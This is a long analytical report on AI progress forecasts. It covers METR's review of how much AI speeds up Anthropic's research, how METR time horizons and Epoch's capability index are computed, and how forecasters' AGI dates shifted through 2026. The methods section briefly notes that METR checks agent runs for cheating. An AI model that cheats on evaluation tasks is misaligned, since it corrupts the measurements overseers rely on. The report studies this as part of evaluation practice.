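METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up. Progress is about 1.9 times as fast as before, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. With Greenblatt's preferred weight on labour, AI would have to make staff a little under four times as productive across all their work to produce that speed-up. With a weight of 0.3, it would have to make them about eleven times as productive, which is close to what employees reported in the October poll. The poll is therefore compatible with METR's estimate if extra labour counts for little, but METR regarded the poll as very weak evidence and did not rely on it.

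People still direct the research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described early signs that it might soon. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now they try far more.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. After METR's report, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the best score on Epoch AI's index had already begun to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. That speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by about the same amount a year later. Each company has sped up once, and coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up. Perhaps Anthropic started large-scale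 reinforcement learning on reasoning later than OpenAI did.

METR partly agrees. It thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, but that AI has been the main cause since. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. This is a poor reply to nostalgebraist, because OpenAI's faster pace lasted too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which reviewed trends up to April, also found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

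OpenAI offers a better test. Its agents now work several times as many hours as its research staff, so if such help doubles the pace of progress, OpenAI's progress should have sped up a second time, after the acceleration in 2024. nostalgebraist sees no sign that the best models are improving at four times the original rate. But outsiders might not see a second acceleration yet, because they know nothing about OpenAI's unreleased models. Anthropic's acceleration looks larger when its internal models are included.

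More money and more researchers could also explain the speed-up. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic has grown fast, but it needs much of that growth just to keep up its pace as ideas get harder to find. Hiring can explain the acceleration only if Anthropic hired researchers faster, or hired better ones, after late 2025 than before, and it isn't clear from public evidence whether it did.

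Computing power for experiments is a stronger candidate for explaining the gap between the two estimates, because METR's confident statement covers only training compute. Counting experiment compute lowered Tadepalli's estimate of AI's share to less than half, compared with METR's 80%. Part of the difference may come from whether a forecaster credits extra experiments to the AI that prompted them or to the chips that ran them. That choice matters when forecasting for a company that cannot buy more chips.

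Anthropic's employees do not agree on the cause either. One of them told METR which explanation they favoured, but it appears in the report only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

### Looking for bottlenecks

METR also asked whether anything would stop the acceleration in the next 12 months. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data. But it has little confidence in this conclusion, because its view of individual bottlenecks changed several times as new information came in. The finding bears on whether labour can replace experiments. If labour could barely replace them, a company with this much extra labour should already be held back by a shortage of chips for experiments, unless it is buying chips just as fast.

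The cost of running the agents may also become a limit. dprkay noted that daily spending by a 90th-percentile researcher at OpenAI roughly doubled between 10 July and 15 August, reaching $7,500 at list prices. If the true cost is a tenth of that, as dprkay guesses, it would be about $190,000 over 250 working days, comparable to paying another employee. Spending would be hard to sustain after a few more doublings.

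### What readers cannot check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made redactions and which conclusions depended on them. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of the bottlenecks, so the 80% figure in particular rests on METR's judgement. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on that judgement "much more than would be ideal".

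Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI's contribution was hard to quantify. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be "a roadmap for others to go faster" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). That reason is plausible, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, which is about to sell shares.

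Other facts bear on METR's independence. One team member had been discussing a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Still, its main conclusion is unflattering to Anthropic, because it contradicts what the company had told the public in August.

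### The August risk report

Anthropic's policy for managing dangerous capabilities sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company reaches this threshold when progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development.

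In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below 2x. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the speedup had exceeded 2x. METR used figures in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97x on one leading indicator. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

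METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In its filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, thinks, based on the published report, that Anthropic has already met it.

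Her reading depends on the baseline. METR compared Anthropic's present pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but the threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If Anthropic progressed faster in some earlier period, the ratio relevant to the threshold is below 1.9. The objection that Anthropic's growth in 2024 and 2025 was unusually slow applies fully here.

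## What a new model's scores tell a forecaster

Most forecasters see the scores published around each public release, mainly METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but never internal data like those METR examined at Anthropic. How much a score should change their minds depends on how accurately it measures the model and on what they already expected.

### How METR computes a time horizon

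METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each is self-contained with a result that a program can check. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates.

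An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR checks the runs for cheating and fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which gives the agent's chance of success on a task of any length:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ h)^s)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half. The exponent s sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the chance is 80%.

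The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a record at the time. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as older models', according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures give an s of about 0.58, a very shallow curve on which the model would succeed at 43% of eight-hour tasks and 30% of 20-hour tasks. Forecasters could therefore see either a record or hardly any progress in the same runs, depending on which horizon they followed.

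A two-hour horizon means that the agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people, and their success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

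Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and the human testers are a small, biased sample. METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because a contractor knows much less about a piece of software than someone who works on it every day. These objections affect the level of the graph more than its slope. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, so is every model's horizon. The doubling time stays the same, but the forecaster has to wait for one more doubling.

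The estimated doubling time has fallen considerably. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), in which Thomas Kwa and colleagues estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster in 2024. METR (2026) added longer tasks in January and found a doubling time of 131 days, a little over four months, for the period since 2023. The old tasks had given 165 days for the same period, and the difference came from the new tasks and a slightly different set of models. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* cites four months for models from 2024 and 2025 together and three months for those from 2025 alone.

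These differences matter because they compound. Horizons grow about 3.3-fold a year if they double every seven months, 6.9-fold if every 131 days, and 16-fold if every three months. The same post predicted that the fast pace would be temporary and would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of companies' computing power and could no longer be scaled up so quickly.

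### Running out of hard tasks

To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it solves. When a model solves many of the hardest tasks, there are few failures left to show where its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The estimates for three successive Claude models show this problem.

| Model | Announced | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | 80% horizon |
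|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20 hours | 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | about 1 hour |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | about 4 hours |

Timothy Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's David Rein stressed how noisy the estimate for Opus 4.6 was. Some accounts still give that model 14 hours, probably because they use METR's first estimate, which METR corrected 11 days later to fix a mistake in its curve fitting.

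When METR measured Mythos Preview, only five of the 228 tasks in its suite were in the longest range, according to the site Tokenfeed. The longest task takes about 30 hours, so the upper limit of 55 hours is longer than anything METR tested. Since May 2026 METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Replacing the suite takes a lot of expert time, because a single attempt at a 100-hour task takes two and a half working weeks.

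The 80% horizon still works for these models because four hours is well within the range of task lengths. Marcus made this point in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* when others said Mythos had broken the graph. He also considers a 50% success rate a low bar and thinks a measure confined to software is weak evidence about general intelligence. But software is the right subject for forecasting automated coding, and by the spring of 2026 the 80% horizon was more informative than the 50% horizon.

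### The index and its trend

A single benchmark usually becomes too easy within one to three years, so Epoch AI combines many of them into one index. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its index value. Because the benchmarks' ranges overlap, two models can be compared on the index even if they never took the same test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150. In 2026 Epoch AI changed its statistical model to estimate uncertainty better and to compare AI models directly, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

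The best score has been rising by roughly 15 points a year. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the 80% horizon would double three times a year, or every four months, in line with METR's estimate for the 50% horizon.

The rule also shows how small the gap between the leading companies is. Jaeho Lee lists GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A two-point lead is worth about seven weeks of the trend. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics alone, but on software engineering it scored 164 against Fable 5.1's 167. Someone forecasting an Automated Coder should care more about the software score.

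The index covers enough models to look for a change of pace. In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a particular date, to each of four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning puzzles. It fitted each curve to the earlier models only and checked how well the curve predicted the models of the next six months, then added one more model to the known data and repeated the test. A flexible curve that has only followed the noise in the earlier scores will predict the later ones badly.

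On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for models without written-out reasoning and one for models with it. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not say exactly how fast progress had become.

On WeirdML, a single straight line fit the results best. Models get only five attempts at each puzzle and no tools, unlike in the work companies have been training them for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the trend. The three measures on which progress did speed up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Other abilities may not have improved as fast.

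### How far one release should move a forecast

A forecaster in the spring of 2026 should already have expected models to keep improving at the faster pace, so a release on that line was no reason to bring a date forward. Only a departure from what the forecaster expected carries information, and Bayes' rule shows how much. For two rival hypotheses about the trend:

odds after the release = odds before × (chance of this score under one hypothesis ÷ chance of it under the other)

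Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months apart, and METR estimated their time horizons at about 5 hours (on the enlarged set of tasks) and 12 hours. If horizons double every seven months, Opus 4.6 should have reached 5 × 2^(2.5/7) = 6.4 hours. If they double every four months, it should have reached 5 × 2^(2.5/4) = 7.7 hours. METR's 12-hour estimate was well above both predictions, which differ by only a fifth.

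Suppose, for illustration, that METR's estimates are typically wrong by a factor of 1.8 in either direction, meaning one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale. The confidence intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview imply factors of about 1.9 and 1.6, so this is a reasonable size. A score of 12 hours is then 1.07 standard deviations above the seven-month prediction and 0.75 above the four-month one. The ratio of the two chances is:

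e^((1.07² − 0.75²) ÷ 2) ≈ 1.3

Someone who thought the two trends equally likely should now give the faster one a 57% probability. If the milestone requires a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, it would arrive 35 months after the release of Opus 4.5 on the faster trend and 61 months after on the slower one. The probability-weighted average falls from about 48 months to about 46.

Taking the same two scores at face value would change the forecast much more. Going from 5 hours to 12 in two and a half months is a doubling every two months, and at that pace the 2,000-hour model would be only 15 months away. But the result favors a two-month doubling time over the four-month trend by only 1.3 to 1, even though a two-month doubling time predicts 12 hours almost exactly. A forecaster who gave the two-month doubling time a 10% chance beforehand, and the four-month trend 90%, should raise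 the 10% to 13%.

Waiting makes it much easier to tell the hypotheses apart than any single launch does, because their predictions diverge over time. The table starts from the same 5-hour model and shows what happens if a later score lands exactly on the four-month trend.

| Months later | Seven-month doubling predicts | Four-month doubling predicts | Odds in favour of the four-month trend |
|---|---|---|---|
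| 2.5 | 6.4 hours | 7.7 hours | 1.05 to 1 |
| 6 | 9 hours | 14 hours | 1.3 to 1 |
| 12 | 16 hours | 40 hours | 3 to 1 |
| 24 | 54 hours | 320 hours | 100 to 1 |

METR's tasks stop being reliable at 16 hours, so settling the matter would take a test that METR did not have in May 2026. More accurate measurements would also help. With an error factor of 1.2 instead of 1.8, the 12-hour result would have favoured the four-month trend by about 20 to 1, though it would also have suggested that neither trend was right.

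When forecasting a new model's score, a forecaster should take into account the other scores already published for that model. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used the relation between general benchmark scores and METR's horizons to predict a horizon of about 16 hours. A month later METR reported at least 16 hours, so anyone who had seen the benchmark scores in April and accepted that relation had no reason to change their forecast in May. Benjamin Todd, who founded the organisation 80,000 Hours, started from Anthropic's own index and expected about 40 hours. METR's result was compatible with both predictions, so it couldn't show which way of converting scores into horizons was better.

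### A higher level or a steeper slope

A result that really is above the trend can mean that progress has jumped once or that it has become faster. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress on Anthropic's index in two months. If this was a one-time jump, Anthropic would be four months further along than expected. If Anthropic kept up the tripled pace, a milestone three years away at the old pace would be one year away.

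Todd considered four explanations, and they predict different things about the models that follow.

| Explanation of the jump | What later models should show | Time to a milestone previously 36 months away |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, or Anthropic catching up with its rivals | The field's old trend | 36 months |
| An unusually large training run | The old pace, after a one-off gain that may fade | 32 to 36 months |
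| General agentic skill | Continuing fast gains, mainly on long tasks | 12 to 32 months, depending on how much the milestone relies on such tasks |
| AI speeding up Anthropic's research | Continuing fast gains on most measures | 12 months if the tripled pace lasts |

The argument that Anthropic was catching up rests on a comparison with other companies. Anthropic had been behind on ECI, and when Naam converted Mythos Preview's score to Epoch AI's scale, it was close to the trend for the whole field. Todd saw a possible conflict between two indexes, but a commenter on his essay pointed out that both graphs use the same Anthropic data. The results don't conflict, because a company that is catching up can release a model far above its own trend but close to the trend for the leading models.

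The price of Mythos Preview supports the idea that it came from a large training run. It cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times the size. No company can make its models five times larger every few months. Such a run brings forward a gain that would have come later anyway. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the earlier trend.

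The AI Futures Project assumes superexponential growth because of general agentic skill, such as planning and correcting mistakes. Another commenter on Todd's essay had become less convinced by this argument, because a junior programmer who can finish a feature in several weeks can't necessarily direct a large project for years.

Todd doubted that AI assistance had caused the jump. He accepted Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that AI made Anthropic's staff about 1.6 times as productive, enough to speed up progress by a factor of about 1.2, but the jump required a factor of three. Anthropic also interviewed the people responsible and said it could attribute the gains it had identified to human research, though it withheld the details. Todd thought the most plausible explanations were the large training run and noise or catching up, but he didn't rule out any of the four.

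He also predicted that Mythos Preview's 80% horizon would be about 6 hours if the model was as far ahead as Anthropic's index implied. METR measured about 4 hours. That was less than he predicted, but Opus 4.6's horizon had been only one hour two months earlier, and the same increase would take eight months at a four-month doubling time. The measurement therefore supported a real jump, but it couldn't show what caused it.

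Later releases are better evidence about the slope of the trend. The unreleased models that METR saw at Anthropic make a one-time jump at Mythos Preview much less plausible, as Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In April a forecaster could reasonably have moved a date by a few months at most, but by November there was a good case for changing the slope too.

Revenue can also show a false change of slope. Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company speeds up. Todd's list of things to watch includes whether the rate holds once Anthropic has most of the revenue. It also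 includes the price of renting chips, which had risen 30% in four months after years of falling by about 30% a year.

### What public launches leave out

Public releases are a biased sample of the models that exist. METR says its graph is not a complete record, because it has limited staff, prefers models that matter for its work on risk, and needs at least one to two weeks for each evaluation. In the spring of 2026 it had no estimates for Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. A forecaster can't infer from a lack of new points on the graph that progress has paused.

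Companies also have stronger models than the ones they sell. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March, weeks before the public knew of it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi notes that OpenAI's published figures on how well its models predict text show a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the company's next internal model. An Automated Coder would probably work inside the company first, so the forecast concerns models that outsiders haven't seen.

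If every model came out six months after its company finished it, the public trend would have the right slope but run six months late. A changing delay distorts the slope. If a company cuts its delay from six months to three over the course of a year, the public sees fifteen months of progress in twelve, so progress looks 25% faster even though the pace of research hasn't changed. If a company lengthens its delay, perhaps for safety testing, progress looks slower than it is.

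OpenAI has published a rate of progress that includes its internal tracking. Its version of ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 for the field since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is 17% faster, a much smaller difference than the doubling METR found at Anthropic. But the periods and benchmarks differ, and Epoch AI's period already includes the speed-up that came with reasoning models.

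Frequent launches cause a different problem. Forecasters usually plot only the models that set a record, and the more models come out, the more likely it is that one sets a record by luck. Suppose four companies release equally good models in the same month, and METR's error factor is 1.8. If the errors were independent, the highest of the four estimates would on average be about 1.8 times too high, which at a four-month doubling time looks like three and a half months of progress. The true effect is smaller, because all the models attempt the same tasks and share some of the error.

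A month with many releases can also get too much weight in a fitted trend line, because every release adds a data point. Epoch AI guarded against this by filling in a value for every day between records, so that busy periods had no more weight than quiet ones. It still found that reasoning models improved faster. Forecasters who react to each launch can give busy periods too much weight, because three small improvements in six weeks feel like more progress than one large improvement after six weeks without a release, even if the models end up at the same point.

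### Benchmarks against real research work

Naam objected in November 2026 that better measurement of benchmarks would not solve the main problem. He compared benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google had disclosed about the tasks their staff give to AI. On his reading, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons extrapolated from ECI are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which is 33 and 41 times longer. He estimates that the original *AI 2027* forecast was more than 100 times too high.

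Naam reached his estimate of 16 minutes by raising the figure implied by OpenAI's data to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools. OpenAI's November report gives success rates for longer tasks, which allow a rough check. Between March and October 2026, agents' success without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's kind of curve, drawn through the two October figures at the middle of each time range, also gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes.

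The same calculation gives a 50% horizon too, and it behaves quite differently:

| OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 19 months |

Naam is therefore right that the 80% horizon in real work has been growing very slowly. The 50% horizon has been growing nearly as fast as on METR's tasks, though from a much lower level. Both estimates extend a curve based on two points. The 80% estimate is less reliable because it is far shorter than the shortest tasks in the data, which take two hours.

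Slow growth in the 80% horizon could mean that AI is still unreliable even at short jobs, or that some requests fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as a missing permission or an instruction nobody could follow. If 15% of requests fail that way, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve as shallow as OpenAI's in October, that makes the 80% horizon eight times shorter. Naam tried to correct for such failures and says his conclusions hardly depend on the correction, but an outsider can only guess how common the failures are.

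OpenAI's figures also have problems. Software classifies whether an agent succeeded and estimates how long a person would have needed, and the September version of the report left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI also warns, as Infobae reports, that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The success rate understates the models' improvement if people hand over harder work as the models get better, and overstates it if they learn which jobs to avoid giving an agent. Google has published data for only one period, so they show a level but no trend. It published them with the release of Gemini 4 Argon, whose entry in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates from 13 October 2026.

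An agent's success depends at least as much on the kind of work as on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring a training run, but only 25% of the time when writing code for the systems that run finished models. They succeeded on 72% of technical questions, but only 29% of the time when building environments for training and evaluating models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. A single time horizon for all AI research averages over these differences, even though the kinds of work agents do worst delay the rest.

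Forecasters had expected a gap between benchmarks and real work, as Naam acknowledges. METR has long said that its tasks are cleaner than paid work, that agents do worse on messy tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work rather than only whether it passes automated tests. People familiar with a project might also do its tasks up to ten times faster than METR's contractors. *AI 2027* used METR's units and said that the gap could be large. The AI Futures Project requires a horizon of years or more for fully automated coding, partly because of this gap.

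A larger gap than expected delays the forecast by a limited amount. If a forecaster allowed for a factor of 10 and the true factor is 33 or 41, the difference is about two doublings, or seven to eight months if horizons double every four months. A slower growth rate in real work would matter more, because an 80% horizon that doubles every 19 months would keep falling further behind a benchmark horizon that doubles every four. Seven months of data from one company, with a changing mix of tasks, is not much evidence for such a slow rate, but neither METR's graph nor ECI can rule it out. OpenAI could reduce the doubt by giving its newest agents the same requests that its researchers made in March.

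## How forecasts moved between GPT-5 and November 2026

Most of the forecasters in this report moved their AGI dates later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. They usually published the old date, the new date and a reason, so readers can check whether the evidence justified each move.

### GPT-5 and the lengthening of 2025

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, and about 50% by the start of 2033. In August, after OpenAI released GPT-5, he lowered these to about 15% and 45% in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

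He had thought it quite possible that much larger reinforcement learning runs would push METR's 50% time horizon to eight hours by then. GPT-5 managed a little over two. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, against 185 in 2024, but the data fitted a single jump in the spring followed by the old pace. He therefore expected a doubling every 170 days over the next two years, which takes GPT-5's horizon to two working weeks around the start of 2028:

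log₂(80 hours ÷ 2.3 hours) ≈ 5.1 doublings

5.1 × 170 days ≈ 2.4 years

An AI that could do two-week tasks with 50% reliability would still be far from automating research. Greenblatt thought AI might start to speed up research substantially once it could do month-long tasks 80% of the time, which was four years away at that pace. He allowed about two more years to automate research engineering, then three months to a year and a half for the rest of research. Together, those steps lead to around 2032. To reach month-long tasks by the start of 2028, task length would have had to double every 96 days, and he gave that a 25% chance.

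A reader asked Greenblatt whether he was making too much of one release, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. That would be a good objection to a forecast based on GPT-5 alone, but Greenblatt was reacting to eight months without the jump he had thought quite possible.

After talking it over with Greenblatt, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI to the end of 2029. They still disagreed about how soon doublings of the time horizon would get easier. Kokotajlo gave about a 35% chance that horizons would double twice as fast as Greenblatt's trend before reaching one month, and Greenblatt gave 10% or 15%.

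The AI Futures Project has published its members' past medians for AGI, meaning AI that matches top experts at nearly everything (TED-AI):

| Date | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 | Lifland: early results from the first timelines model, and higher scores than he expected on research tasks |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: Lifland's argument about the gap between benchmarks and real automation. Lifland: the finished model |
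| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: the talk with Greenblatt. Lifland: corrections to the model, and METR's trial in which AI slowed developers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events running slower than *AI 2027*. Lifland: early results from the new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model |

Lifland's forecast date moved four years later over nine months, mostly because he and his colleagues fixed their own equations. Little of the change came from news about AI. The one outside result he cites, METR's trial, tested tools from early 2025.

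The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2026) attributed the pessimism of late 2025 partly to reasoning skills carrying over to other tasks less well than hoped. Models trained on maths and code had become much better at both but could not reliably book a flight. 80,000 Hours also argued that more than two-thirds of the gain from reasoning models came from letting them think for longer, and that companies could not keep increasing thinking time without far more chips.

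Rob Wiblin, who had made that case, partly withdrew it six months later. His *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) cites a Redwood Research analysis of METR's tasks, which found that AI still cost around 3% as much as a person as the tasks got longer. Models were thinking for longer mainly because people gave them bigger tasks.

### Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that her forecast already looked much too conservative.

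She did not rely on the 12-hour figure, which was very uncertain. METR estimated that 19 software tasks in its suite would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With ten months left, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. Her new guess was a time horizon of more than 100 hours.

Cotra also suspected that very long tasks might not be much harder than long ones. Nobody can usefully split a one-hour debugging job among several people, but a project of several person-years consists largely of jobs that take a few weeks. An agent that can reliably do 80 hours of work might therefore manage much bigger projects, with some copies planning and others doing the parts. She expected this to work for surprisingly many projects, but not all.

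Her estimate for the fuller milestone, AI taking over all of AI research during 2026, stayed at the 10% she had given in January. Other forecasters, including some usually more bullish than her, had told her this seemed a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 she thought it was about right. Research judgement still seemed a long way off, but she could no longer point to a solid trend that ruled out full automation within the year.

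Greenblatt reversed his August revision in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), raising his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. In a footnote, he gave separate estimates for two versions of the milestone. He gave 30% to the point where a company would rather lose everyone working on AI research than go back to the AI of 2020. He gave roughly 26% to full automation, where losing all those people would slow the company by only about 5%. The second estimate is almost the same as the 25% he started with in January 2025, though there was now a year less for it to happen.

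Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both beaten his expectations. He would have put this down mostly to normal variation, but then Opus 4.6 beat them too. His own experiments also changed his view. He had set agents to work on two very large software projects with results that were easy to check, and they did what looked like 3 to 12 months of a person's work on them. He had expected agents' time horizons on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, and now estimated about 20 times.

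He also gave evidence on the other side. On a hard AI research task, the same set-up made a few days' to a little over a week's progress, mainly because the agents chose poor ideas and spent too long on small adjustments. He thought taste was improving much more slowly than the ability to carry out long tasks. His median for the weaker milestone was early 2031, about a year after Cotra's.

In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland also moved their medians for an Automated Coder (AC) earlier, Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier. The AI Futures Project attributed the change mostly to METR's data. The forecasters had assumed that horizons doubled every five and a half months. After METR revised its task suite and several new models came out, Kokotajlo changed this to four months and Lifland to four and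 a half. Kokotajlo had also lowered the horizon he thought an AC would need.

They noted that Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. They also noted that some company researchers they respected still expected automated AI research sooner than they did. They gave these researchers' opinions a little weight, because if nobody inside the companies thought an AC possible by 2029, that would be good reason to doubt it.

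Cole, a LessWrong writer who works on the mathematical theory of ideal learning agents, suspected in 2025 that much of the apparent progress came from models overfitting to benchmarks. He expected METR's measurements to show this before they reached eight hours. When METR published its score for Opus 4.6, he conceded a bet with Kokotajlo and wrote that he now thought very short timelines were more likely than not. He said he had underestimated how much ability companies could gain by spending money on training transformers, but he thought he might be overcorrecting, because he had still seen few convincing original ideas from language models.

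### Spring and summer 2026

By March, Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on human feedback, had written that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends and that forecasters no longer had strong quantitative evidence against transformative AI coming soon. In January, Wiblin said he would be shocked by fully automated AI research in 2027, could imagine it in 2028, and found it plausible by 2029 or 2030. In July he moved each date a year earlier. He cited the early arrival of useful agents, faster revenue growth and Anthropic's reports that AI was speeding up its work, but he thought agents were still bad at messy jobs such as running a shop.

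In August the AI Futures Project changed its method substantially and began to extrapolate mainly from coding uplift. Its forecasters said their dates had become only slightly earlier and that they were somewhat more confident in them. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029. When a reader asked whether OpenAI's Astra model had influenced the forecasts, an author answered that it had not, because they already allowed for a more powerful model every few months.

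### The November revision

Less than three months later, the forecasts moved again, by much more. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI probably caused about 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three.

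All of the authors now expect a SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's median was previously around 2030. The authors' estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

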